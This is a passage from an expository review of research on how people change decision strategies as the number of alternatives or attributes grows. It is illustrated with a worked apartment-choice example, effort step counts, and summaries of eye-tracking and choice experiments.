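The number of profiles had no overall effect on how satisfied the women were with the choice. In an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), by contrast, shoppers bought jam less often from a stand with 24 flavors than from one with 6. The dating results suggest that people can change how they choose without feeling overwhelmed. Screening may even keep a long list bearable, though Lenton and Stewart caution that theirs is a single study and that choosing a partner may be a special case.

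### Predicting choices without knowing the rule

If people stop trading off attributes when there are many alternatives, a statistical model that assumes trade-offs should predict their choices less well. Johnson and Meyer (1984), in *Compensatory Choice Models of Noncompensatory Processes*, tested this with choices among apartments. They fitted a compensatory model, which estimates a weight for each attribute from people's choices, and had people think aloud to follow how they decided.

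As Johnson and Meyer had expected, participants' use of attributes and the weights in the model both changed with the number of apartments. They had also expected the model's predictions to become less accurate, but accuracy did not fall. This is probably because a model with very unequal weights can imitate a cutoff, as it did for the tenant who put a weight of 8 on rent.

Good predictions are therefore weak evidence that people are making trade-offs. Because the weights change with the number of alternatives, a letting agent who estimated tenants' weights from choices between two apartments could misjudge what the tenants would choose from a list of twenty, even if their tastes stayed the same.

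### Where the change begins

The earlier experiments put the change somewhere above three or four options, but the newer evidence makes the boundary less clear. The students in Stone and Schkade's study already read differently with four systems than with two, and their search score changed more between two and four systems than between four and eight. In Lenton and Stewart's study, 39% of the women reported some elimination with only four profiles. Lenton and Stewart tested no number of profiles between 4 and 24, so the sharp fall in averaging could have come anywhere in that range.

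These averages can't show whether individual people change gradually or abruptly. Suppose ten people each switch to elimination all at once, the first at three options, the second at four, and so on up to twelve. The share of people who eliminate then rises by ten percentage points with each added option, even though nobody changed gradually. A researcher would have to test the same people at many set sizes to distinguish the two patterns. Stone and Schkade had each student choose from all three set sizes, but they tested no size between four and eight, so they could not have located a student's switching point precisely.

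A theoretical paper, *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), suggests another way to think about the threshold, as the number of options left to inspect. It models a shopper who inspects options one at a time, at a cost, and wants a search plan that limits regret. With a large menu, the shopper hesitates to continue after each inspection. Once few enough options remain, the shopper inspects them all, so the behavior changes partway through a single choice.

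The favorites folders fit this idea fairly well. Among women who used the folder, the average number of saved profiles was about 3.5 with 24 to choose from and about 4.5 with 64, so a list 2.7 times as long added only about one profile to the shortlist. These averages are approximate because the questionnaire offered ranges, not exact counts. Still, they suggest that people cut a list down to a handful before comparing closely, whatever its original length.

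Making the options better may not remove the need to cut their number. *Reducing cognitive demand fails to mitigate choice overload* tested four set sizes and used each person's earlier ratings to compare the item they chose with the best one available. When the options were made more appealing, the quality of the choices fell substantially as the sets grew. In the more demanding condition, it stayed largely stable. The experiment was small and did not identify the rules participants used to choose, but it suggests that a long list can be hard to choose from even when the options are good.

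People also differ too much for a single threshold to describe them all. Eleven of Payne and Braunstein's participants did not change rules. In Stone and Schkade's experiment, the search scores had a standard deviation of about 0.4 at each set size, more than the difference between the average scores for two and eight systems.

Some of this variation may come from how clearly people know what they want. Lenton and Stewart expected women with higher standards for a partner to keep using compensatory rules in larger sets. The results were in that direction, but most of the relevant effects were not statistically significant. Lenton and Stewart also cite Alexander Chernev's experiment with chocolates, in which people with a well-defined ideal were more likely to examine a large selection one option at a time, while the others went attribute by attribute. A tenant who already knows how much extra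 rent a shorter commute is worth can apply that figure to each new apartment, while someone who has to work it out while choosing has more reason to start with a cutoff.

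## What people do when attributes are added

Suppose the letting agent keeps the original four apartments but adds four facts about each. The table gives the new scores, with weights in brackets, beside the totals from the first four attributes.

| Apartment | Total on first four | Light (2) | Kitchen (2) | Storage (1) | Heating (1) | Total on all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 87 |
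| B | 61 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 103 |
| C | 63 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 | 93 |
| D | 52 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 101 |

A tenant who used all eight attributes would now choose B and rank A last. But the tenant may not want to add up 32 weighted scores, and might pay less attention to the four new attributes. The tenant might never look at them, or might read them but give them no weight. The tenant might also give them less weight than they deserve, which is closest to what Olshavsky's participants did. Or the tenant might merge them into a single impression of comfort and treat it as a fifth attribute. The next table assumes that "less weight" means half and that the impression is the average of the four new scores, with a weight of 2.

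| Response to the new attributes | A | B | C | D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses them all at full weight | 87 | 103 | 93 | 101 | B |
| Never looks at them | 70 | 61 | 63 | 52 | A |
| Looks, but gives them no weight | 70 | 61 | 63 | 52 | A |
| Gives them half their weight | 78.5 | 82 | 78 | 76.5 | B |
| Merges them into one impression | 76 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 68 | A |

The tenant chooses A because the four merged attributes now count as one. Merging does little harm in itself, since the tenant would still choose B if the impression had a weight of 6, the combined weight of the four attributes.

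### Why the tenant is still using weighted addition

With eight attributes, the formula for weighted addition has eight terms, from w(1)·x(i,1) to w(8)·x(i,8). Setting w(5) through w(8) to zero removes the last four terms and leaves the others unchanged. A gain of w(j)/w(k) points on attribute k still offsets a one-point loss on attribute j, as long as neither weight is zero. One point of rent is therefore still worth four points of quiet, and the rule is still compensatory for the remaining attributes.

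The same holds for the other responses. Halving the new weights changes the exchange rate between old and new attributes, but people can still trade one against the other. Merging four scores into an average with a weight of 2 is the same as giving each score a weight of 0.5. Merging would add a noncompensatory step only if the tenant combined the scores differently, for example by judging the whole group by its worst score.

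Some researchers would call the shortened sum noncompensatory. Pachur (2022), in *Strategy selection in decisions from givens*, classifies a weighted sum over only some of the attributes this way because an ignored attribute can't make up for a bad score elsewhere. A good kitchen indeed can't make up for an apartment's other faults if the tenant never reads about kitchens. But under this definition, anyone who skips an attribute has stopped using a compensatory rule, so the claim that people skip attributes and keep their rule would be false by definition. It is more informative to ask whether people still make trade-offs among the attributes they do use.

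### Telling the responses apart

Economists call ignoring an attribute "attribute non-attendance" and study it mostly in discrete choice experiments.

*Modeling Eye Movements During Decision Making* (Wedel, Pieters and van der Lans, 2022) separates perceiving a piece of information from judging its value. An eye tracker records perception fairly directly. The eye picks up fine detail only within about two degrees of the point it is aimed at, so a person has probably not read a score they never looked at. But a person can look at a score and still give it no weight, so researchers also need the person's choices to find out whether the score mattered.

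Choices alone have the opposite weakness, because someone who never reads about heating will choose the same way as someone who reads about it and doesn't care. People may ignore an attribute because it is irrelevant to them or because they want to simplify a hard task, as Jiang, Street and colleagues (2025) point out in *How do Design Characteristics Affect Respondent Engagement?*, and only the second reason is a response to complexity.

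Jiang and colleagues used a model that groups people by the attributes that seem to affect their choices. As in the shortened sum above, the model sets the coefficient of an ignored attribute to zero, and everyone who uses an attribute has the same coefficient for it. The model can be used to estimate how many people ignore at least one attribute, but it can't be used to test whether people kept the compensatory rule, because it assumes they did.

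An attribute's average weight can fall because everyone gives it less weight or because some people ignore it, and these are also easy to confuse. Hindsley, Morgan and Whitehead (2026), in *Non-Attendance to Attribute Non-Attendance in Stated Preference Research*, reanalyzed a survey about restoring Sarasota Bay in Florida, in which each plan came with a one-time tax. When they allowed for a group that ignored every attribute, the model put 24% of respondents in it. Among the others, the estimated weight of the tax was 50% larger than in a model that treated everyone alike.

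Merging attributes is the hardest response to detect. An eye tracker would show that the person read every attribute, and a choice model would show only that the weights of the merged attributes had become smaller or more equal.

People ignore some attributes even in choice experiments that aren't designed to overload them. Hindsley and colleagues cite a review of 32 articles in which, on average, only 47% of respondents considered every attribute, with a range from 6% to 100%. So researchers have to vary the number of attributes to learn what adding more does.

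### Medicines with three to eight attributes

Spinks and Mortimer (2016), in *Lost in the crowd?*, used an eye tracker to measure which attributes people ignored. They asked people at an Australian university to choose between a conventional medicine, a complementary medicine and neither, in four choices about joint pain and four about insomnia. The medicines had between three and eight attributes, such as side effects, price and who recommended the product. The number of attributes rose over the eight choices for half the participants and fell for the rest. Spinks and Mortimer counted an attribute as ignored if a participant never looked at it for either medicine.

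The table gives the share of the 32 participants with usable recordings who looked at every attribute.

| Attributes shown | Joint pain | Insomnia |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 88% |
| 4 | 100% | 78% |
| 5 | 63% | – |
| 6 | – | 56% |
| 8 | 53% | 50% |

Part of this fall occurs because a longer list gives people more chances to miss something. If people missed each attribute 8% of the time, about half would see all eight and 78% would see all three. The actual shares with three attributes were 88% and 100%, so participants missed each attribute more often when there were more of them.

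Even so, participants read most of the attributes that Spinks and Mortimer added. Going from three to eight attributes raised the number of attributes a participant ignored by about 0.9, according to the regression coefficients. People therefore looked at roughly four of the five extra attributes for at least one medicine. The regression also suggests that the number ignored levels off at around eight attributes, though the evidence for this is weak.

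The number of attributes was a better predictor of skipped attributes than the order of the choices, a late appointment or the participants' backgrounds. Most participants said that all the attributes were potentially relevant to them, so indifference probably doesn't explain most of the skipping. Up to 31% never looked at the warnings on the label, and about one in six, on average, never looked at the price.

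The sharpest drop came between four and five attributes, when pictures of the product labels first appeared. The labels added much more to read at once, so the drop may reflect how the information looked as well as the number of attributes. Some attributes also appeared only in the largest choices. If people skipped the traffic-light logo, for example, they could have done so because it was one attribute too many or because a logo is easy to overlook.

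Many participants read an attribute for one medicine but not for the other. In the insomnia choice with eight attributes, 19% looked at neither price, and about another quarter looked at only one. Someone who knows one price can reject that medicine as too expensive, but can't compare the two medicines on price. Such partial reading falls between ignoring an attribute and ignoring an alternative, and it makes a person's search uneven.

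Spinks and Mortimer's experiment is good evidence that people read more selectively when attributes are added. It can't show whether people kept making trade-offs, because the researchers did not record how participants combined what they had read.

### Choice experiments from 2025

*Information Processing Patterns during Choice* (Elgayar and Yegoryan, 2025) supports the finding about selective reading. In its three experiments, which used different product categories, people ignored more attributes when there were more of them, though those who cared more about the product ignored fewer. Attention to price fell less than attention to other attributes as choices became more complex, whereas participants in the earlier medicine experiment often missed the price. One possible reason is that the people choosing medicines were not spending their own money, while Elgayar and Yegoryan's experiments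 included choices with real consequences.

In a vaccine experiment, *Are Discrete Choice Experiment Results Robust to Omitted Attributes?* (2025) found that adding an attribute left the relative weights of the attributes unchanged, as one would expect if people kept the same exchange rates. But it made choices less consistent on average. People who were hesitant about vaccines became less consistent, while willing people became more consistent. Stable weights don't prove that people used a compensatory rule, since a compensatory model can also fit choices made by elimination, as Johnson and Meyer found with apartments.

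Jiang and colleagues kept the number of attributes at five but varied how many differed between the alternatives. Their 1,432 respondents each chose between two descriptions of ill health 21 times. Each description gave the severity of a person's problems with mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In half of the designs, the two descriptions always matched on two of the five attributes, so people had only three differences to weigh.

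| Method of constructing the pairs | Used all attributes, five differing | Used all attributes, three differing |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | 28.4% | 30.8% |
| Ngene software | 24.6% | 54.2% |
| SAS software | 22.3% | 49.4% |
| Bayesian | 22.6% | 28.2% |

The share of people who took every attribute into account rose under all four methods. It roughly doubled with the two software packages but rose by only two to six percentage points with the other methods. Having fewer differences to weigh seems to help people take every attribute into account, but how much depends on which pairs they see.

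In the group estimates, between 22% and 45% of respondents, depending on the method, chose as if they cared about only one attribute when all five differed. As with the tenant who considers only rent, we can't tell from the model whether these people were still using a compensatory rule.

When only three attributes differed, these single-attribute groups shrank to 8% under one method and disappeared under the others. This might mean that people had started to weigh attributes against each other, but the lexicographic rule could produce the same result. Someone who uses that rule and cares most about pain has to turn to a second attribute whenever the two descriptions have the same level of pain. The model would then show that two attributes affected this person's choices, even though the person never made a trade-off.

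Another response to too many attributes is to make no active choice. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that a person with many attributes to consider may fall back on the default option. For example, a tenant might stay in their current apartment even if another were better on every attribute, so that choosing it required no trade-offs. The paper presents this pattern as plausible but doesn't test it. Still, an experiment without a "none of these" option may miss a common reaction.

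### Extra alternatives also make people skip attributes

In the eye-tracking experiments in *Influence of non-attendance on choices with varying complexity*, participants ignored significantly more attributes when there were more alternatives, so ignoring attributes is not a response only to extra attributes. They also ignored both attributes and whole alternatives more often with four products to choose from than with two. Similarly, Timmermans found that people use fewer attributes when there are more job candidates.

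Elgayar and Yegoryan found that people put in more effort when there was an intermediate number of alternatives, but that a very large number overloaded them and made them ignore more attributes. The effect of going from two alternatives to four might therefore depend on how demanding the choice already is.

These results make the division between the two effects less clear, but they don't show that people keep the same rule when alternatives are added, because people who eliminate alternatives also leave attributes unread. If adding attributes and adding alternatives both make people skip attributes, the two effects must differ in the rule people apply to the attributes they don't skip.

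### When all the information is on display

Pachur provides the strongest evidence that extra attributes can also change the rule people use. He studied "decisions from givens", in which people see all the information at once and don't have to uncover or remember it. Many researchers had expected people to use compensatory rules in such choices because looking up information takes so little effort.

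Pachur reviewed 28 studies that had classified each participant by the strategy they used to choose between two alternatives. The share of participants who used a noncompensatory strategy ranged from 0% to 81% and tended to be high in studies with many attributes. Those studies also tended to show good and bad scores differently for each attribute, as in "brown or green" for one and "round or wedge-shaped" for another, instead of using plus and minus signs throughout. Because the two features usually occurred together, the review alone could not show which one mattered.

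Pachur's explanation draws on how people count. Most people can see at a glance that there are three or four objects, but have to count larger numbers one by one. Pachur suggests that someone comparing two options on four attributes may take in the good scores almost at once, but can't do this with eight. He also expected the good scores to be harder to pick out when every attribute had its own symbols.

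He tested both factors by having people choose the more valuable of two diamonds in each of 120 trials. Each diamond had either four or eight attributes, such as size, color and clarity, and each attribute had only a good and a bad level. Some participants saw the same pair of symbols for every attribute, while others saw a different pair for each. Everyone first practiced until they knew which symbols were good, and the weights of the attributes stayed on the screen.

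Pachur then used each person's choices and response times to work out which of three strategies fitted best. Weighted addition and the equal-weight rule are compensatory. Take-the-best, which is the lexicographic rule applied to pairs like these, is noncompensatory.

| Experiment | Participants | Compensatory, 4 attributes | Compensatory, 8 attributes | Take-the-best, 4 attributes | Take-the-best, 8 attributes |
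|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 87.5% | 50% | 12.5% | 45% |
| Second | 160 | 90% | 78.8% | 1.25% | 10% |

Guessing was the best-fitting strategy for everyone else. Take-the-best was more common with eight attributes in both experiments, while the type of symbol had no credible effect on strategy. Of the two explanations the review suggested for the mixed results, the experiments support only the number of attributes.

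The effect was much smaller in the second experiment, where Pachur added breaks and longer training, so tiredness and unfamiliar symbols may have produced part of the large shift in the first. Many participants in the second experiment still added up eight attributes, but the median choice with that many took about 12 seconds, compared with a little over 4 seconds with four.

The pairs of diamonds may have contributed too. In the first experiment, Pachur chose the eight-attribute pairs so that take-the-best and weighted addition always led to different choices. This made the strategies easier to tell apart, but it also made the diamonds in each pair more evenly matched. The better diamond led by about 0.3 points on average, compared with 0.6 to 1.0 with four attributes. Participants with eight attributes therefore had more to add up and less to gain from adding it up, which could have pushed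 some of them towards take-the-best.

Some of the apparent change of rule might also be selective attention. A person who adds up only the four most important attributes and ignores the other four will often choose the same diamond as someone using take-the-best. Pachur checked this by adding the shortened sum to the candidate strategies. In the first experiment, it fitted only three of the 18 take-the-best users better than take-the-best did. But the two strategies disagreed on just 14 of the 120 pairs, so few choices could distinguish them. In the second experiment, they disagreed on only 10 pairs, and the shortened sum fitted some users of every other strategy better than their original strategy did.

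The experiments contradict the claim that extra attributes never change the rule. They also show that the rule can change even when all the information is in view. The results are still compatible with extra attributes changing the rule for fewer people than extra alternatives do. In the second experiment, the share using take-the-best rose by about nine percentage points, and Payne's 1976 study of 18 people could easily have missed an effect of that size. Pachur's results can't show how many individuals would switch rules, because each participant saw only one number of attributes. They also can't show how people would choose from a longer list of diamonds, because participants never saw more than two at a time.

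In the second experiment, Pachur estimated that the typical participant who kept the compensatory rule with eight attributes failed to carry it out and guessed instead on 29% of choices, compared with 8% for one with four attributes. Guessing is right half the time, so someone who adds up all eight attributes but guesses on 29% of pairs would pick the better diamond about 85% of the time. Across all possible pairs with eight attributes, take-the-best without any guessing from failed execution picks it 84% of the time.

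## Why the two numbers should have different effects

The most common explanation for changes of strategy is that people trade accuracy against mental work. The psychologists Lee Roy Beach and Terence Mitchell developed this idea in 1978. In their model, as Payne describes it, a person picks the strategy that best balances the expected benefit of a correct decision against the work of reaching it. The benefit is larger when the outcome matters more or the person has to answer for it, and the work is greater when the task is complex.

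Payne thought this account fitted the effect of added alternatives "very nicely". Weighing eight apartments takes more work than weighing four, so people look for an easier rule. But adding attributes also makes the choice more work, and most people seem to keep making trade-offs anyway.

### Counting the work

*Effort and Accuracy in Choice* (Johnson and Payne, 1984) measures the effort a decision rule takes by counting its small mental steps, such as reading a number, multiplying or comparing. For weighted addition, we assume that the tenant reads a weight along with every score and compares each new total with the best one so far.

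With m apartments and n attributes, this takes 2mn readings, mn multiplications, m(n − 1) additions and m − 1 comparisons. The sum is

2mn + mn + m(n − 1) + (m − 1) = 4mn − 1.

A table with four apartments and four attributes therefore takes 63 steps. Doubling either the apartments or the attributes raises this to 127. The full rule's step count therefore can't explain why people respond differently to added alternatives than to added attributes.

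In their computer simulation of decision rules, Payne and colleagues report 28 steps for a two-by-two table and 400 for an eight-by-eight one, while the formula gives 15 and 255. They also count other steps, such as moving from one piece of information to the next. Adding one move for every number read gives 23 and 383, which removes most of the difference. Counting these moves doesn't change how adding alternatives compares with adding attributes, because the number of moves also depends only on m × n.

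Multiplying two numbers may well be harder than comparing them. In *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice* (1988), Bettman, Johnson and Payne trained people to use six decision rules and had them choose among two to six job candidates described by two to four attributes. They found that the number of steps predicted both how long people took and how much effort they reported, as long as each type of step could have its own weight.

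The comparison here changes little if some steps take more effort than others. Both enlarged tables need 64 readings and 32 multiplications. The only difference is that four apartments with eight attributes need four more additions (28 rather than 24) and four fewer comparisons (3 rather than 7) than eight apartments with four attributes.

### Elimination saves effort in both tables

Now suppose the tenant uses elimination by aspects and half of the remaining apartments pass each cutoff. This is close to the simulation by Payne and colleagues, in which scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. Of the three cutoffs they tried, 500 gave elimination the best balance of effort and accuracy.

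With eight apartments, the tenant reads eight scores in the first round, four in the second and two in the third, for a total of 14. With four apartments, the tenant reads six. For m apartments, the total is m + m/2 + m/4 and so on, which is always less than 2m. The total doesn't depend on the number of attributes, as long as there are enough to finish the elimination.

Each score takes two steps, one to read it and one to compare it with the cutoff. Elimination therefore takes 28 steps with eight apartments and 12 with four. Compared with weighted addition, it saves 99 steps with eight apartments and four attributes, and 115 with four apartments and eight attributes. If people only wanted to save effort, adding attributes should increase their use of elimination at least as much as adding apartments does.

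This count assumes the tenant knows which attribute to check next. If the tenant has to find the largest remaining weight before each round, elimination takes 43 steps with eight apartments and 40 with eight attributes. The savings are then 84 and 87 steps, so the puzzle remains.

Payne describes a related calculation by Eric Johnson, which compared elimination with the additive-difference rule. Adding alternatives raised the effort of elimination only slightly, but quickly raised the effort of the additive-difference rule. With six attributes, the additive-difference rule took much more work than elimination when there were six alternatives, but could take less when there were two. This may explain why people often eliminate first and make trade-offs once only a few options are left. The calculation doesn't explain why they wouldn't also start eliminating when a short list gains attributes.

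### Several shortcuts cost the same

The other shortcuts described earlier also save work. The next table gives the number of steps for each of them and for elimination, again assuming that half the apartments pass each cutoff and that the tenant knows which attributes to use.

| Procedure | 4 apartments, 4 attributes | 8 apartments, 4 attributes | 4 apartments, 8 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted addition on all attributes | 63 | 127 | 127 |
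| Weighted addition on half the attributes | 31 | 63 | 63 |
| Adding all scores without weights | 31 | 63 | 63 |
| Screening on one attribute, then weighing the others | 31 | 63 | 63 |
| Elimination until one is left | 12 | 28 | 12 |

With eight apartments, screening on rent takes 16 steps and leaves four apartments. Weighing those four on the other three attributes takes another 47 steps, for a total of 63. With eight attributes, screening on rent takes 8 steps and leaves two apartments. Weighing those two on the other seven attributes takes another 55 steps, so the total is also 63.

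For a table of any size, the three middle procedures each take 2mn − 1 steps. With any of them, the tenant can work through either enlarged table in 63 steps, the same number needed at first. Because the three take equal effort, any preference among them must come from how each shortcut affects the choice.

Payne and colleagues simulated how accurate different rules are and how many steps they take. They measured accuracy on a scale where a random choice scores 0% and weighted addition, by definition, scores 100%. Weighted addition took 160 steps on average. Elimination took about 85 steps and scored between 54% and 67%, depending on the type of problem. Eliminating down to three alternatives and then using weighted addition took about 104 steps and scored between 66% and 84%. These averages pool tables with two, five or eight alternatives and two, five or eight attributes, so they can't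 show whether adding alternatives reduces the accuracy of elimination more than adding attributes does.

### Attributes can be ignored unread

Adding attributes may affect choices differently from adding alternatives because people know something about an attribute before they read any scores. This is a conjecture, not a finding from the experiments or simulations above.

A tenant can see from a column's heading what the column is about, and so roughly how much it matters. A tenant who doesn't care about storage can skip that column without reading it. A row's heading is usually just a label such as "Apartment E", which gives no clue to whether the apartment is any good, so the tenant has to read something about the apartment to have a reason to drop it. Even reading one score and rejecting the apartment if the score is too low is a form of screening.

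The tenant can also limit the damage from skipping attributes by choosing ones with low weights. If scores run from 0 to 10, an attribute with a weight of 1 can change the gap between two apartments by at most 10 points. In the example with four apartments and eight attributes, quiet, storage and heating each had a weight of 1. Without them, the totals are 86 for B, 84 for D, 81 for C and 71 for A. The order is the same as with all eight attributes, but the tenant needs 79 steps instead of 127.

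By contrast, a tenant who ignores four of eight apartments at random has an even chance of missing the best one, and the resulting loss is limited only by the range of the scores.

This suggests why extra attributes need not change the rule. A tenant with four apartments and eight attributes can use only the four most important attributes, which brings the table back to four by four and 63 steps under the same rule. With eight apartments and four attributes, the tenant must decide which four apartments to keep before returning to a four-by-four table. Halving the attributes would also reduce the work to 63 steps, but the tenant would have to give up two attributes that were important enough to keep in the first case. Screening on one attribute lets the tenant still use the other three to compare the remaining apartments.

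The example with eight apartments shows that screening isn't always the better choice. A tenant who uses only rent and distance picks E. A tenant who screens on rent with a cutoff of 7 keeps B, C, E and H, then weighs the other three attributes and also picks E. A tenant who adds all the scores without weights picks A, the best of the eight, and each of the three methods takes 63 steps.

The argument therefore explains why screening becomes one natural response to a longer list, but not why everyone should screen. This fits the experiments reasonably well, since people given more alternatives eliminated more and also used fewer attributes.

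### The risk of a single cutoff

Screening also becomes less risky with more alternatives and riskier with more attributes. When there are more apartments, the best one is likely to be better overall, so it is less likely to fail on any given attribute. When there are more attributes, each contributes less to an apartment's total, so one bad score is weaker evidence that the apartment is bad overall.

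A simple model gives a rough estimate of these effects. Suppose all attributes matter equally, the scores on different attributes are unrelated and follow a bell curve, and each apartment has an even chance of passing the cutoff. The table shows how often a single cutoff removes the best apartment.

| Apartments × attributes | Chance of removing the best apartment |
|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | about 29% |
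| 8 × 4 | about 22% |
| 4 × 8 | about 35% |

Extra apartments make the cutoff safer and extra attributes make it riskier, even though screening takes the same number of steps in both enlarged tables. An effort-accuracy account can therefore explain the difference if it includes both the risk of error and the work saved.

These percentages depend on the assumptions. A cutoff on rent is safer in all three tables if rent matters much more than the other attributes, and far riskier if better apartments tend to have higher rents. The model doesn't show that people know these risks, though they might learn from experience that a single bad score is a poor reason to reject something they know a lot about.

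### Testing the argument with known and equal importance

*The Effects of Attractiveness, Dominance, and Attribute Differences on Information Acquisition* (Bockenholt, Albert and colleagues, 1991) provides some evidence that people leave attributes unread when they can see their names. Sixteen students each made 84 choices between two vacation destinations. They could always see the names of ten attributes, such as temperature and landscape, but had to select an attribute to see how the two destinations scored on it.

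The students looked at about five of the ten attributes on average. They looked at more when the two destinations were closely matched, and fewer when one was at least as good as the other on every attribute.

Bockenholt and colleagues explain this with a model in which a person compares the two options on one attribute at a time and adds up the differences. The person stops when one option's lead reaches a threshold k:

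|[v(x,1) − v(y,1)] + [v(x,2) − v(y,2)] + …| ≥ k,

where v(x,i) is the value the person places on option x's score on attribute i. With a very high threshold, the person reads everything and adds it all up. With a very low one, the person may decide on the first attribute that separates the options, much as under the lexicographic rule.

In this model, a person can leave half the attributes unread without changing the rule. The reason is slightly different from the one above: the person stops when the lead is large enough, even if the remaining attributes are important. The experiment also used only one table size, so it didn't test what happens when attributes are added.

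The conjecture is easier to test by changing how much attributes differ in importance. If they are all equally important, the tenant can no longer use the headings to decide which to skip, and an arbitrary decision can change which apartment wins. For example, after dropping quiet, storage and heating, the tenant still has five attributes, of which size, light and kitchen each have a weight of 2. To get down to four, the tenant has to drop one of those three. D wins if the tenant drops size, C wins if the tenant drops light, and B stays in front if the tenant drops the kitchen.

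Payne and colleagues ran an experiment in which the attributes were either nearly equal or very unequal in importance. Sixteen students at Duke University chose among four gambles, each with four possible outcomes. Each outcome had the same probability in every gamble, so the probabilities worked like attribute weights. In one set they were 22%, 26%, 24% and 28%, and in another they were 3%, 2%, 9% and 86%.

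The next table gives the averages for choices without a time limit. As before, a lower search score means that people read more by attribute, and here the attributes are the outcomes.

| Measure | Nearly equal probabilities | Very unequal probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes opened | about 41 | about 31 |
| Share of time on the most likely outcome | 33% | 42% |
| Search score | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| Unevenness of time across attributes | 0.19 | 0.45 |
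| Unevenness of time across gambles | 0.015 | 0.020 |

When the probabilities were very unequal, the students concentrated on fewer outcomes, as we would expect if people skip what they know to be unimportant. But they also did more of their reading one outcome at a time, across the gambles, and spread their time less evenly over the gambles, which suggests that some used a noncompensatory rule. Knowing which attributes matter can therefore encourage people to base their choice on a single attribute, as well as to skip the unimportant ones.

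The results for nearly equal probabilities also count against a simple version of the argument. If equal importance makes attributes harder to skip, we might expect people to eliminate more, but the students showed fewer signs of elimination. One reason may be that adding scores without weights is a more attractive shortcut when attributes are about equally important. In the simulation, when some alternatives could be worse than others in every respect, this shortcut achieved 89% of the possible improvement with nearly equal weights, but only 67% with very unequal ones. In both cases, it took about half as many steps as weighted addition. People can therefore save effort and still make trade-offs even when they have no attribute to skip.

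All the choices in this experiment had four gambles and four outcomes. A better test would add attributes under both conditions to see whether people turn to elimination more often when the new attributes are as important as the old ones. It could also include attributes whose importance people don't know, such as technical specifications for an unfamiliar product.

Some people in the diamond experiments by Pachur (2022) changed rules even though they could see the weights, so knowing which attributes matter least evidently isn't enough to make everyone keep the same rule.

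### When the alternatives come ranked or labeled

If the argument is right, people should find it easier to ignore alternatives that come with a reliable sign of their quality. Suppose a letting agent who knows the tenant's tastes ranks the eight apartments from best to worst. The tenant can take the top four and compare them by weighted addition in 63 steps, without setting a cutoff. They could then ignore extra apartments at the bottom of the list, much like extra attributes of little importance.

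A label can have the same effect. A shopper may skip a brand that has disappointed them before, without reading anything else about the product. This is still a form of elimination, because the brand is an attribute, but it takes less effort because the shopper doesn't have to look anything up. A ranking also saves effort, because someone else has already compared the apartments.

People also ignore alternatives for no good reason. In the Tokyo elections, for example, being on the front page of the pamphlet helped candidates even though a lottery had put them there. People can drop an alternative without reading anything about it, simply by stopping before they reach it, but they then risk missing the best option.

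A direct test would show people lists of four and eight apartments, either in random order or in an order they had reason to trust. If the argument is right, the longer list should increase elimination less when people have reason to trust the order. People might take the first apartment on a trusted list without comparing any, so the researcher would need to record what they read as well as what they chose.

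### Simplifying the problem before choosing

Payne's review covers two other explanations for why people's methods depend on the task. One comes from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who compared decision making to perception. In their account, a person first edits a problem into a simpler form, for example by treating outcomes as gains or losses or by dropping anything that two options have in common. The person then evaluates the result in the same way every time.

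The strongest evidence for this account comes from changes in wording. In one problem, people choose between two programs to fight a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. Most prefer to save 200 people for certain when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but most prefer a gamble in which everyone might die when the same outcomes are described as deaths. The new wording doesn't make the choice any harder, so a trade-off between effort and accuracy can't easily explain the reversal.

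Payne thought it was unclear how this account would explain the effect of adding alternatives. The account fits the usual response to added attributes better. A person who ignores some attributes and makes trade-offs among the rest has simplified the problem without changing how they evaluate it. The account doesn't explain why a person with too many alternatives wouldn't simplify the problem in the same way.

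Paying people more for a good choice could help separate the two explanations. It should lead them to read more if they skip attributes to save effort, but it should matter less if skipping is closer to a perceptual habit. Payne also notes that perceptual effects should be similar for most people, whereas people differed widely in the experiments on added alternatives.

### Learned rules of thumb

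The other explanation in Payne's review is that people have learned when to use each strategy. Gordon Pitz proposed in 1977 that researchers describe decision making as a set of rules, each linking a condition to an action. When a situation meets the condition, the person takes the action without consciously considering the alternatives. Payne's example is someone who has learned to start eliminating options whenever a choice has many of them.

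This would explain why some people eliminate alternatives even from short lists they could easily compare in full, because they are following a habit that usually works. It would also explain why people differ so much, since their experiences differ. And it implies that people may keep using a strategy long after it has stopped working well for them.

Some evidence suggests that people notice what they are doing. One of Payne's 1976 participants, faced with a long list of apartments, said "I'm not going to work through all the characteristics" and began eliminating apartments. This remark shows that the participant connected the method with the length of the list, but not that they calculated which method was best. Payne also cites research on birds, which adapt to the demands of a task without any sign that they consciously weigh pros and cons.

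In the experiment by Payne and colleagues, the students' accuracy rose from 33% to 63% of the possible improvement over chance between the first and second halves of the session when they had only 15 seconds for each choice. Without a time limit, accuracy hardly changed. The students seem to have learned to cope with the deadline within about 40 choices.

By itself, the learning account doesn't explain why people would learn to eliminate when there are many alternatives but not when there are many attributes. Payne suggests that people gradually learn which strategies give good results with little effort for different kinds of task. If so, the number of steps and the risk of error could shape people's habits even if they don't think about either while choosing. People would learn that a cutoff is a fairly safe way to shorten a long list, and that they can usually skip the less important facts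 when there are only a few options.

People may also need to justify their choices. Payne cites a suggestion by Paul Slovic and colleagues that part of choosing is finding a short, coherent set of reasons for the decision. This could favor elimination in long lists, because a tenant who picks one of eight apartments has seven rejections to explain, and "too expensive" is an easy explanation. Adding attributes gives the tenant more possible reasons for each rejection without adding rejections, and may make it harder to defend a rejection based on a single fault.

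## Whether the difference depends on how strategy is measured

Researchers can infer different decision rules depending on whether they look at what people read, say or choose. In one Dutch experiment, people read less evenly when they had more attributes to consider, but not when they had more alternatives. This is the reverse of the usual result, partly because of how researchers measure uneven reading.

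### More attributes, less even reading

In *Do information search patterns reflect integration rules?*, Kerstholt (1990) had 21 young men choose apartments on a computerized information board. Each man chose once from each of four tables, with either three or six apartments and either four or eight attributes. Every attribute had three levels, such as a rent of 300, 600 or 900 guilders. Kerstholt left out apartments that were good on every attribute.

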